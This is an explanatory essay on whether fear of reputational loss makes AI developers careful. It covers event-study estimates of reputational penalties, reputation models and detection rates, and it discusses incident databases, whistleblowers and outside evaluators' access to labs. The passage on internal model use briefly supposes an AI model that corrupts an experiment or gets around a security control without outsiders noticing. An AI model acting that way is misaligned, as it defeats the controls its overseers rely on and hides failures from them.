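# Reputational deterrence and AI developers: does getting caught lead to caution?

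## What a reputational penalty is and how it is measured

Reputational deterrence is the idea that a company takes care because it fears that customers, investors, staff and partners will desert it if its failures become public. Even without a regulator, customers can leave or demand a discount, lenders can charge more, and engineers can take jobs elsewhere, so the company has a reason to spend money on preventing failures. Economists have looked for this effect since the early 1980s, in false advertising, product recalls, air crashes and accounting fraud. It is also one possible reason for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to be careful with systems that could do a great deal of harm.

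When a company's failure becomes public, how much the company loses affects whether it is more careful next time and whether other companies become careful before they fail too. Most of the evidence on the size of the loss comes from share prices.

Who can inflict the loss also matters. A counterparty is anyone who deals with the company by choice, whether as a customer, investor, supplier, employee or partner. For example, a hospital that licenses a diagnostic model is a counterparty of the model's developer. A third party is someone harmed by the company who has no dealings with it to withdraw, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi that somebody else ordered. The pedestrian can still sue or complain to a newspaper.

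### Four costs of exposure

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to banks, skips part of the security testing to launch early, and the chatbot then gives strangers other people's account details. Once a newspaper reports this, the developer faces four different costs:

- **Fines and damages**, which go to regulators and to the people who sue.
- **Repair**: the engineers who fix the fault, the outside investigators, the new controls.
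- **Lost illicit gains**, meaning profits that depended on the misconduct. The developer now has to pay for the testing it skipped, so its costs rise to where they should have been all along.
- **Lost trust.** Some banks cancel. Others stay but want a lower price and a harsher contract, and investors want a higher return for the risk.

A reputational penalty is the value a company loses because others trust it less, not counting fines, damages and repair costs. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) defines it as the expected loss in the present value of a firm's future cash flows due to lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs. Present value is what future money is worth today, so the loss from a customer who would have stayed ten years includes the income from all ten.

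A reported 10% fall in share price after a scandal combines all four, which deter in different ways. If investors are only pricing in a fine, the deterrent is the law, and the same company would have little to fear in a country without that law. Losing illicit gains deters very little on its own. A company that only gives back what it gained by cheating is no worse off than if it had been honest, and since it may never be caught, it still has a reason to cheat.

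### How an event study works

The price of a share reflects what investors think the company's future profits are worth. Bad news should therefore quickly lower the price by roughly the value investors think the company has lost. But share prices also move every day for unrelated reasons. An event study estimates the effect of news on a share price by comparing the share's actual return (the percentage change in its value) with the return predicted without the news. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the usual procedure, which dates back to the late 1960s.

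The researcher first fixes the event date, which *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (2023) defines as the day the market first learns of the event. The researcher then sets an event window around that date, which should be as short as possible and commonly runs from one day before the news to one day after.

Next comes the share's normal behaviour. The researcher takes an earlier stretch of trading, 250 days in MacKinlay's own example, and fits a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the market's:

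share's return = α + β × market's return + an unexplained remainder

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% on a day when the market falls 1%. The constant α is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. The calculation excludes the event window so that the news cannot distort the estimate of normal returns.

The line then gives a predicted return for each day in the event window. The actual return minus the predicted return is the abnormal return, the part of a share's return that market movements do not explain. The sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the total effect.

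A hypothetical company is worth $100 billion, with a β of 1.2 and an α close enough to zero to ignore. Over the three days around the news, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 4.2%. The predicted fall is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $3 billion in market value.

The $3 billion estimate is less reliable the more the share price moves for unrelated reasons. If its unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 1.5%, the figure for three days is about 2.6% (1.5 times the square root of three), so a 3% fall is barely larger than an ordinary three-day swing. Researchers therefore average over many companies so that the unrelated movements cancel out. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, regard estimates for single firms as case studies, and most claims that a scandal cost one company billions are sensibly read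 that way. Even averages can mislead when the companies' shares move together. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, found an average fall of 0.89% that was no longer statistically significant after corrections for this.

### From the fall in value to the penalty

The abnormal return covers all four costs of exposure at once. To isolate lost trust, economists use a residual method, which subtracts everything else they can put a number on:

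reputational penalty = market value lost − expected legal costs − expected direct costs

If investors expect the invented company to pay $0.4 billion in fines and $0.6 billion for repairs, the remaining $2 billion of the $3 billion is the estimated reputational penalty. This assumes the company had no illicit profits to lose.

The $2 billion is what remains of the loss after subtracting the other entries, so any error in them changes it. If investors expected $1 billion in fines on the day of the news and a court later set them at $0.4 billion, a researcher who subtracts the actual fine will report a reputational penalty of $2 billion when the true one was $1.4 billion. Karpoff and colleagues assume that actual fines match, on average, what investors had expected, which is reasonable over hundreds of cases but close to a guess for a single case.

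Their own study covers all 585 companies against which US federal authorities brought enforcement actions for misstated accounts between 1978 and 2002. The 384 with usable data lost an average of 38% of their market value, summed over the days with news about the case. Fines and class-action settlements account for 8.8% of the dollars lost. Another 24.5% is what the study calls the readjustment effect, the loss of the value that the false figures had added. If a firm worth $150 reports false figures that raise its value to $165, the extra $15 is an illicit gain that disappears when the truth comes out, even if nobody trusts the firm less. The remaining 66.6% is the reputational penalty, which is more than seven and a half times the legal penalties.

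That residual includes more than lost trust. It also covers repair costs, such as the time managers spend on the investigation and the money spent on new controls. Some other errors understate the loss: 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange during the proceedings, and the study could not count losses on days when their shares did not trade. When the three economists allowed for unreported defence costs as large as all the fines and settlements together, reputation still made up more than half the total loss. So the basic finding looks solid for accounting fraud. But the percentages should not be carried over to a faulty chatbot, because false accounts destroy the information that investors and lenders rely on, and the study describes the losses as unusually large compared with those for other kinds of misconduct.

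*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) has cleaner data because, from 2001 to early 2011, UK financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over and then published the finding and the penalty in one notice. Neither investors nor the researchers had to guess the fine. The researchers estimated normal returns over 260 days and measured the reaction to the notice over three days. Shares fell by an average of 1.68% relative to normal returns. Subtracting fines and compensation, which came to 0.27% of market value, leaves a reputational penalty of 1.41%, about five times the payments.

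Armour and colleagues also checked whether that 1.41% was lost illicit profit. If it was, companies that had made money from the misconduct, for instance by mis-selling investments, should have lost more than companies that had merely been sloppy, for instance by failing to protect customers' data or carrying out orders late. They found no difference between the two groups, but the comparison used only 26 cases and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

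### What share prices miss

The method works fully only when the news surprises investors. If half of the story reached them two weeks early, the event window misses the price reaction to that half. Leaks are common even under a regime of official secrecy. Armour and colleagues began with 83 cases and excluded 28 because the news was already public. They dropped another 15, some because the notice gave no figure for compensation, some because the company had changed hands, and five because other news about the company appeared within a day of the announcement. That left 40. When they put nearly all the discarded cases back, adding in the price reaction on the day of the leak, the average fall shrank from 1.68% to 0.92%. The smaller fall was not statistically significant on one standard test, but it was on a second test based on ranks. MacKinlay also lists events with an unclear or partly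 expected date among the less successful uses of the method, such as new regulation, which politicians debate in public for months.

News about one company can also move the industry index used to estimate how its shares would have performed without the news. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of the chipmaker Intel, which announced long delays to its next manufacturing technology in July 2020. Intel's shares fell sharply and those of its rival AMD rose. AMD's rise would have pushed up an industry index that includes it, so a prediction based on that index would be too high for Intel, and Intel's loss would look bigger than it was. A scandal that makes investors doubt a whole industry has the opposite effect, because the index falls too and the company's loss looks smaller than it was. Johannesson and colleagues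 think AI makes the problem worse. In February 2026, for example, shares in three established publishers, Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, fell after the AI company Anthropic released a tool for legal work.

Turbulent markets magnify errors in the estimate of β. If the estimate is off by 0.3, the resulting error is a negligible 0.15% on a day when the market moves 0.5%, but 1.8% on a day when it moves 6%, which is more than the entire average effect in the British study. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu reran an earlier study of what political connections were worth to companies during the 2008 financial crisis, when daily returns passed 6% on several of the event days. The effect disappeared once they compared the connected companies with a portfolio of other shares that had tracked them beforehand. They still consider the ordinary method reliable for short windows and events whose timing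 is more or less random.

Slow losses are harder to measure from share prices. A bank with a three-year contract may not leave until the contract ends. The share price reflects that loss on the day of the news only if investors foresee it. Otherwise the loss appears later, when many other things are also moving the price. Measuring returns over a longer period does not help much, because small errors in the predicted return add up month after month. The test also loses statistical power. MacKinlay calculates that with 50 companies and a true effect of 1%, a test on daily returns detects the effect 94% of the time, and a test on monthly returns only 12% of the time. Contract renewals, sales and staff departures are better evidence of this kind of damage, when they are available.

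A company without traded shares has no daily price to study, only the valuations that investors agree on when they put in new money, often many months apart. A penalty to one division of a very large group is nearly as hard to measure. If the hypothetical $2 billion penalty fell on a parent company worth $2 trillion, it would lower the share price by 0.1%, far too little to notice.

The last gap is that a share price, even in principle, reflects harm only so far as investors expect the company to pay for it. If the victims are third parties who cannot win in court, and customers do not much care, a company can do terrible damage without its share price moving. A flat share price after an accident is therefore evidence only about shareholders' losses.

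### From the size of a loss to conduct

Even a large, well-measured penalty does not prove that anyone became more careful. An event study tracks investors' reactions and stops a few days after the news. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the company then changes its testing, release dates or staffing, and a company that has lost a lot may put its effort into hiding the next failure. Karpoff and colleagues measure only shareholders' losses, but managers make the decisions. A chief executive who expects to leave before the trouble surfaces may not give those losses much weight.

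A reputational penalty also deters the company that was caught differently from other companies. The company that was caught has already lost the money, so it has a reason to change only if a second failure would cost it more, and customers who no longer expect much from it have less trust left to withdraw. Other companies can take the loss as a warning, but they will discount it by their own chance of exposure. Karpoff and colleagues studied only firms that the authorities had caught, and they point out that no solid figure exists for how many escaped. In the simplest calculation, caution is worthwhile when the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of caution. If managers at a rival read about the $2 billion penalty and put their own chance of exposure at one in ten, they have an expected penalty of $200 million to weigh against the cost of more testing. That expected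 penalty falls to zero if they think nobody will ever look.

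## When the fear of exposure makes caution pay

Multiplying a penalty by the chance of exposure treats caution and exposure as one-time events. In practice, a company pays for testing every year, and losing buyers' trust reduces its earnings in every later year. Around 1980, economists worked out how to compare the yearly spending with the lost earnings, mostly with consumer products such as hamburgers, aspirin and washing machines in mind.

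### The premium that buys honesty

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when a company would keep its promises if no court could enforce them. They assume managers care only about wealth, not honesty. They also assume that buyers know who made each product and freely share what they learn, so a company that cheats one customer loses all of them.

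Even the threat of losing customers does not always prevent cheating. If competition pushes the price down to what a good product costs to make, an honest company earns nothing beyond its costs, so it gives up nothing by losing its customers. It could make a quick profit by selling a shoddy product at the same price. Every company would therefore cheat, and buyers would expect this and pay only the price of a shoddy product. Honesty is more profitable only when the price is far enough above cost that the extra profit on future sales, discounted to today, exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler describe this premium as "protection money" that consumers pay.

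A company's trust premium is the extra profit it earns because buyers expect it to be careful. That profit would normally attract competitors who undercut the price, but buyers who understand that the premium gives a seller a reason to be careful distrust one that charges too little. In Klein and Leffler's account, companies instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, a logo or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending uses up the extra profit and serves as collateral for the company's promise to be careful.

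Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats reputation as an asset that a company builds at a cost. A newcomer cannot prove that its product is good, so at first it has to sell at the price of the worst product on the market. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an earlier version of the article, derives the price that results:

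price of a good product = its cost + r × (its cost − the cost of the worst product)

Here r is the interest rate over the time between one purchase and the next. Say a good product costs $10 to make, the worst one costs $6, and r is 10%. The price is then $10.40. A company that secretly switches to the worst product makes $4.40 on one sale and then has to leave the market. An honest company makes 40 cents now and 40 cents in every later period, which is also worth $4.40 today. A newcomer loses $4 on its first sale and then earns 40 cents a period, worth $4, so the premium just repays the cost of building its reputation.

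When discovery is slow or unreliable, it takes more money to keep a seller honest. If buyers need three periods to notice the switch, the 40 cents has to rise to $1.32. If they notice only one time in five, it has to rise to $2. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of quality that is hard to detect even after purchase. Shapiro (1982) also found a more general effect of delay in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*: sellers who set their quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see it.

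### Probability and severity

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) reasoned that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit, allowing for the chance and size of the punishment, is greater than what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. For someone indifferent to risk, only the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity matters, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion deters as much as a 50% chance of losing $20 million. Both cost $10 million on average. The rare $1 billion loss is the stronger deterrent for someone who dislikes risk and the weaker one for someone who enjoys it.

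Judges have long believed that the certainty of being caught deters offenders more than the harshness of the sentence. Becker points out that this would be true only if offenders like risk. Founders of AI companies probably like risk more than most people do. If so, frequent discovery of small failures would keep them more careful than an occasional huge scandal would.

In criminal law, a state that cannot afford many police can compensate with harsher sentences, and Becker notes that English-speaking countries tended to do this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Nobody sets the size of a reputational penalty, however. Customers withdraw as much business as suits them, and they have no reason to withdraw ten times as much just because only one failure in ten comes to light.

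### The condition

These ideas combine into one test. A trusted, careful company earns a profit of P a year. Its future profits, discounted at a yearly rate r, are worth P/r today. Cutting corners saves it s a year. Each year, somebody finds out with probability q. From then on, the company is careful but earns a fraction f less than before.

One year of cutting corners therefore gains the company s and exposes it to a chance q of losing f × P/r. Caution pays if

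q × f × P/r ≥ s

The company faces the same comparison every year until somebody finds out, so if cutting corners pays once, it pays every time. The trust premium, f × P, is the part of the yearly profit that depends on being trusted. If exposure would cost the company all its profit (f = 1), the test reduces to Shapiro's result. In that case, with a saving of $4, a discount rate of 10% and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the yearly profit must be at least $2 for caution to pay.

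A company with P = $100 million, r = 10%, q = 0.2 and f = 5% has later profits worth $1 billion. Exposure would cost it 5% of that, or $50 million, and a one-in-five chance of exposure makes the expected loss $10 million. The company will therefore spend up to $10 million a year on caution.

| Case | r | f | Later profits (P/r) | Most it will spend on caution a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 5% | $1 billion | $10 million |
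| Small penalty | 10% | 0.9% | $1 billion | $1.8 million |
| Short horizon | 30% | 5% | $333 million | $3.3 million |

The 0.9% is roughly the average share-price fall that Maréchal and colleagues found after cyber incidents. A 30% discount rate suits a company that thinks only of the next few years. At that rate, a dollar of profit earned five years from now is worth 27 cents today, compared with 62 cents at 10%.

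The chance of discovery matters just as much, and the 20% figure is only an assumption. If it were 2%, the limit in the starting example would drop to $1 million. Expected fines and damages would raise the limit, because the company risks those as well.

The assumption that the company is careful after exposure is doubtful. With 5% less profit to protect, its limit falls to $9.5 million, unless exposure brings closer scrutiny, which raises q.

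### The same terms for an AI lab

Most of an AI lab's profits lie in the future, which at first sight favors caution. Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). A company growing like that has far more to lose than its current profit suggests. Klein and Leffler likewise argue that growing firms need a smaller premium to stay honest. If profits in the starting example grew by 5% a year, they would be worth $2 billion instead of $1 billion, and the company would spend up to $20 million a year on caution.

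But growth can also raise the cost of caution. Testing may cost much less than launching late, if latecomers lose the market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If a delay costs a company a fixed share of its future profits, faster growth raises the cost of the delay and the cost of exposure by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out. The company in the starting example would accept a yearly cost of up to 1% of its value (20% of 5%) however fast it grew. A belief that the next two or three years will decide the race also raises r, as in the short-horizon case.

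Fast product cycles have mixed effects as well. Klein and Leffler expect reputation to work best for things people buy often, because a company that cheats soon loses its customers. Many AI customers pay by the month or by the request, so those who can switch easily can leave within weeks. But a flaw that takes two years to surface may be in a model the developer replaced eighteen months earlier, and buyers may decide that it no longer matters, which would lower f.

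How careful the fear of exposure makes a developer depends heavily on whether buyers blame the model or the whole company. Klein and Leffler argue that a firm with many products has a stronger reason to be careful if customers who are unhappy with one product stop buying the others too. A company that sells office software, cloud computing and a chatbot could lose sales of all three if a chatbot scandal makes customers distrust the company. If customers would keep buying its other products, the profits from those products give it no extra reason to be careful with the chatbot.

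Klein and Leffler also count as collateral investments that a company cannot resell and long contracts it cannot escape. AI labs have plenty of both. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would still owe this money if customers left. But while computing power is scarce, Anthropic could probably pass much of the capacity on to others, so these contracts are weaker collateral than their size suggests.

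### Quality that buyers cannot judge even after use

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers learn a product's quality as soon as they use it. Economists call a product or service a credence good when buyers cannot properly judge its quality even afterwards, as with car repairs or medical treatment. A bank that licenses a chatbot can see whether it answers customers' questions, but cannot easily tell whether the developer looked for rare failures, and a year without a data leak may reflect good security or luck. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats AI services as credence goods and adds that the market increasingly includes small providers with less reputation to lose.

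*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) reports an experiment with 936 participants on what keeps sellers honest in such markets. Buyers needed either a major or a minor treatment but did not know which. Sellers found out, then chose which treatment to provide and what to charge. Without safeguards, sellers provided too little in 53% of the cases where they could, and the market produced less than 20% of the possible gains.

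The researchers then let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Buyers traded more and sellers overcharged less, but sellers skimped on treatment as often as before. Only the sellers earned more from the extra trust. Competition lowered prices without making sellers more careful, which fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a company with no premium has nothing to protect. A liability rule worked far better, raising the gains to more than 80% of the maximum.

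It was harder for reputation to work in the experiment than in real markets because buyers knew only their own history with a seller and had no news reports to consult. But buyers always learned whether their treatment had worked, which made it easier for reputation to work than it is in real markets. The liability rule was also stronger than any real law, because it completely prevented sellers from providing too little. Liability for AI is much less certain. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it is still unclear whether contractual limits on liability will hold up when AI systems act on their own.

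### Managers, failing companies and honest mistakes

The condition treats a company as a single decision-maker that lives forever. A manager who has a 15% chance of leaving each year, and who won't care about the company after leaving, discounts its future at about 30% a year even if shareholders use 10%. The most the manager would spend on caution then falls from $10 million to roughly $3.3 million, as in the short-horizon case.

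A known departure date is worse. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a company will close, no premium can keep it honest in its last period. Buyers therefore refuse to pay a premium in that period, which removes the company's reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. If the date is uncertain, a premium can still keep the company honest. But a manager who plans to resign next spring knows the date and buyers don't, so they keep paying for care that the manager no longer values.

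Founders who stay in charge have longer horizons. Rijo reports that Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and Mowshowitz expects them to run the company more or less indefinitely. Early departures are therefore less of a worry there than at a company whose hired executives move on every few years. However, voting control does not show how much weight the founders give to distant profits.

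A company close to failure has little future profit to protect. Suppose the company in the starting example has an even chance of failing this year for reasons unrelated to exposure. Its expected later profits are then worth $500 million, and the most it would spend on caution falls to $5 million. If launching early would raise its chance of survival by five percentage points, the early launch is worth $50 million, ten times that limit. Anthropic does not look like such a company. Its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year was mostly an accounting charge, and Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. The problem is more likely at smaller developers that need a successful release to raise their next funding round.

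Buyers may also punish an honest mistake as severely as negligence. Suppose a careful company still has a 10% chance each year of a failure that looks like carelessness, while one that cuts corners has a 20% chance. Caution now lowers the risk by only ten percentage points, so the company will spend about $5 million on it instead of $10 million. If caution didn't lower the risk at all, the company would spend nothing on it.

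Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, built a model in which this problem comes from inaccurate reporting. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, and users can pay for media reports that identify unsafe ones with some accuracy. If every user follows the reports, the payoffs in the model imply that safety pays when

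(2 × accuracy − 1) × benefit of being adopted ≥ cost of safety

With the paper's typical values, a benefit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1, reports have to be right at least 62.5% of the time for caution to pay. Reports that are right half the time give no incentive for caution, because they condemn safe and unsafe developers equally often. The values are invented, so we can't use the 62.5% to judge how accurate real journalists need to be.

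Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where buyers judge quality imperfectly even after use, and found that better companies still end up with more customers because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. So reputation still rewards care to some extent, as long as careful companies have visible failures less often than careless ones.

In the simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, accurate reports made developers careful, so users stopped paying for the reports and adopted every product without checking. Cutting corners then became profitable again, until enough users went back to checking. For 38.6% of the starting points, the market collapsed instead, with no developer making safe products and no user adopting any product.

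## How likely a developer is to be found out

A real AI developer's yearly chance of exposure may be far from the assumed 20%. It depends on the kind of failure, because customers and investors can react only after someone notices the harm, works out that an AI system caused it and identifies the company that built the system. Someone also has to publish the story, and readers have to believe it.

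A failure is exposed only if all five steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, only 17% of failures are exposed. If four steps have a 90% chance and one has a 10% chance, less than 7% are exposed. Making the other four steps certain to succeed would raise that only to 10%.

### Where the trail breaks

A developer is likely to be found out when a bank's chatbot, running on the developer's model, gives customers' account details to strangers. Customers see the leak, the bank knows whose model it licensed, and newspapers want the story. Many other AI failures are harder to trace to a developer.

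Nobody outside a lab can see what goes wrong with a model that only the lab uses, and labs use their own models heavily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, examined this kind of use in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. If a model used this way corrupted an experiment or got around a security control, no customer would notice. The public could learn of it only from the company, its staff or an evaluator that the company had let in.

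Outsiders can also suffer harm without learning that AI caused it. For example, a landlord who rejects a rental applicant because software scored them as a bad risk usually doesn't mention the software.

Even when AI is known to have been involved, the developer may be hard to identify, because many companies build products on another company's model. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) ran into this problem in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* when they matched incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, to companies listed on US stock exchanges. In 27 cases, more than one listed company was a candidate, and two people working independently chose different companies in 14 of them. In 222 of the 307 incidents they matched, however, the same company had both built and operated the system.

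Anonymous misuse is even harder to trace to a developer. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a $25.6 million financial scam that criminals carried out using general-purpose AI. Even after the victim of such a scam discovers the loss, often only the criminals know which model they used.

Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. This is where the records led:

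| What the researchers could identify | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A US-listed company | 307 | 22% |
| No organization they could match with confidence | 400 | 29% |
| Only individuals or generic actors | 398 | 29% |
| A private company | 243 | 17% |
| A foreign-listed or delisted company | 41 | 3% |

A journalist might have matched some of the 400 unmatched cases to organizations with more work, so the table probably overstates how often the organization involved can't be identified. But these incidents all attracted enough publicity to enter the database, which omits failures that nobody noticed or reported.

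### A baseline from accounting fraud

The collapse of one of the world's largest audit firms made it possible to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden, but no comparable study estimates the share of AI failures that does.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the aftermath of the Enron scandal to estimate how many corporate frauds normally go undetected. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, an energy company. When the scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old problems, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also examined them more closely.

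They counted only frauds that had begun before November 30, 2001, so the companies could not have changed their behavior in response to the extra scrutiny. They also assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. If so, any difference in the rate of revealed fraud comes from how hard people looked:

share of frauds normally detected ≤ rate revealed at other companies ÷ rate revealed at former Andersen clients

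For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of frauds. The true share would be lower if the investigators of Andersen's clients also missed some frauds, as they presumably did.

The best estimate of the probability of detection is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It ranges from 0.29 for fraud that auditors uncovered to 0.52 for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, took enforcement action, depending on the definition of misconduct. Dyck and colleagues use "fraud" loosely, since companies generally settled these cases before any court ruled on intent.

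The most important assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If they were more fraudulent, the method would underestimate how often fraud was ordinarily detected. The assumption seems reasonable, though nobody can check it directly. Earlier accounting research found that Andersen was about as rigorous as its rivals, and its conviction, which was overturned on appeal, was for obstructing justice, not bad auditing.

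The one-third estimate is the share of frauds that are ever detected, while the condition for caution uses the chance of being found out in a given year. If a failure could come to light at any time over three years, a one-in-three chance overall is about 13% a year. At that rate, the company in the starting example would spend up to $6.3 million a year on caution instead of $10 million.

AI failures could be easier or harder to detect than fraud. A fraudster tries to hide the fraud, whereas a chatbot that gives dangerous advice does so in front of a user who can take a screenshot. But public companies must publish audited accounts, and there is no similar routine for checking a model's behavior inside a lab. A detection rate of one third may therefore be too low for embarrassing product failures and is probably far too high for internal ones.

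### Journalists and incident databases

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined who exposed the frauds in all reported cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, the SEC and auditors exposed fewer than one would expect, while employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to information or stood to earn a reward. The prospect of a better reputation did little to motivate them, except for journalists in large cases.

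That doesn't fit AI well, because a journalist gains much more from a story about a famous company or a shocking harm than from one about a small developer whose model gives slightly wrong drug doses.

Incident databases reflect these preferences. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,705 entries, each represented by a media article, from three of the main collections. One of the three, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, automatically crawls the web for news reports. The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary submissions, and Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society rather than AI companies or governments.

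The databases are better at preserving evidence than at finding it. A buyer can use them to see that a developer has had six similar failures, which could matter a lot for trust, but they seldom reveal a problem that no reporter or user has described in public.

Incident totals are also hard to interpret. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla matched. These companies run AI systems for enormous numbers of people, and journalists watch them closely, so we cannot tell from the counts alone whether the companies are less careful. Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 109 new incident IDs for February to April 2026, but some cover events from other months.

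Reporting can be much more complete, as it is for collisions between aircraft and wildlife. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of these collisions reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, and at least ten others supplied the rest. Bird strikes are easy to recognize, and pilots, mechanics and airport staff all have somewhere to report them. People often have nowhere to report a harmful chatbot answer, and may not recognize it as harmful in the first place.

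### Staff who speak out

Employees are the most likely source for what happens inside a lab, but they also have a lot to lose. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who declined to sign, expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

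OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized after the report and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. But the threat could deter employees even if it was never carried out. An employee who thinks speaking out carries a 20% chance of losing $2 million in equity faces an expected cost of $400,000 and usually gets no reward for it.

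The terms of the agreements became public only because some people talked despite them. Nobody can count the warnings that former staff withheld while the agreements were in force.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect employees who go to a newspaper, which is how customers would find out.

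### Evaluators need access

An outside evaluator can test a public model without the developer's help, but needs permission to test a private model or read internal records, and the developer can refuse. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

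In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it wanted to narrow the gap between what outsiders know about its systems and what it knows itself. It also said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

The terms of outside review have changed quickly. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, but it did neither. For METR's November 2026 assessments, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended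 on it.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Access to private data helped them reach that second judgement, which Anthropic did not stop them from publishing.

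In the companion assessment of research speed, METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ..." METR added a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

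Readers still cannot check much of what METR found. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the complete text, Anthropic refused. In the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a copy in confidence by December 11. He argued that a good reason to keep material from the public did not justify keeping it from Parliament.

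None of this implies that Anthropic was hiding a failure. Its commercial reason is plausible, and a company with no interest in scrutiny would be unlikely to let METR in. But a company that did want to hide a failure could give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Access is also voluntary, so a lab that expects an evaluator to find something bad can choose not to invite one. Anthropic and other companies now face some public pressure to invite evaluators, since they have signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

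Safety ratings need less access to developers, so they uncover less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give letter grades to leading developers. In the July 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The experts rely on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. They can penalize a lab for not publishing a safety plan, which gives even a secretive lab some reason to publish one, but they are unlikely to discover that a lab has ignored its plan.

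### What investors can read in company filings

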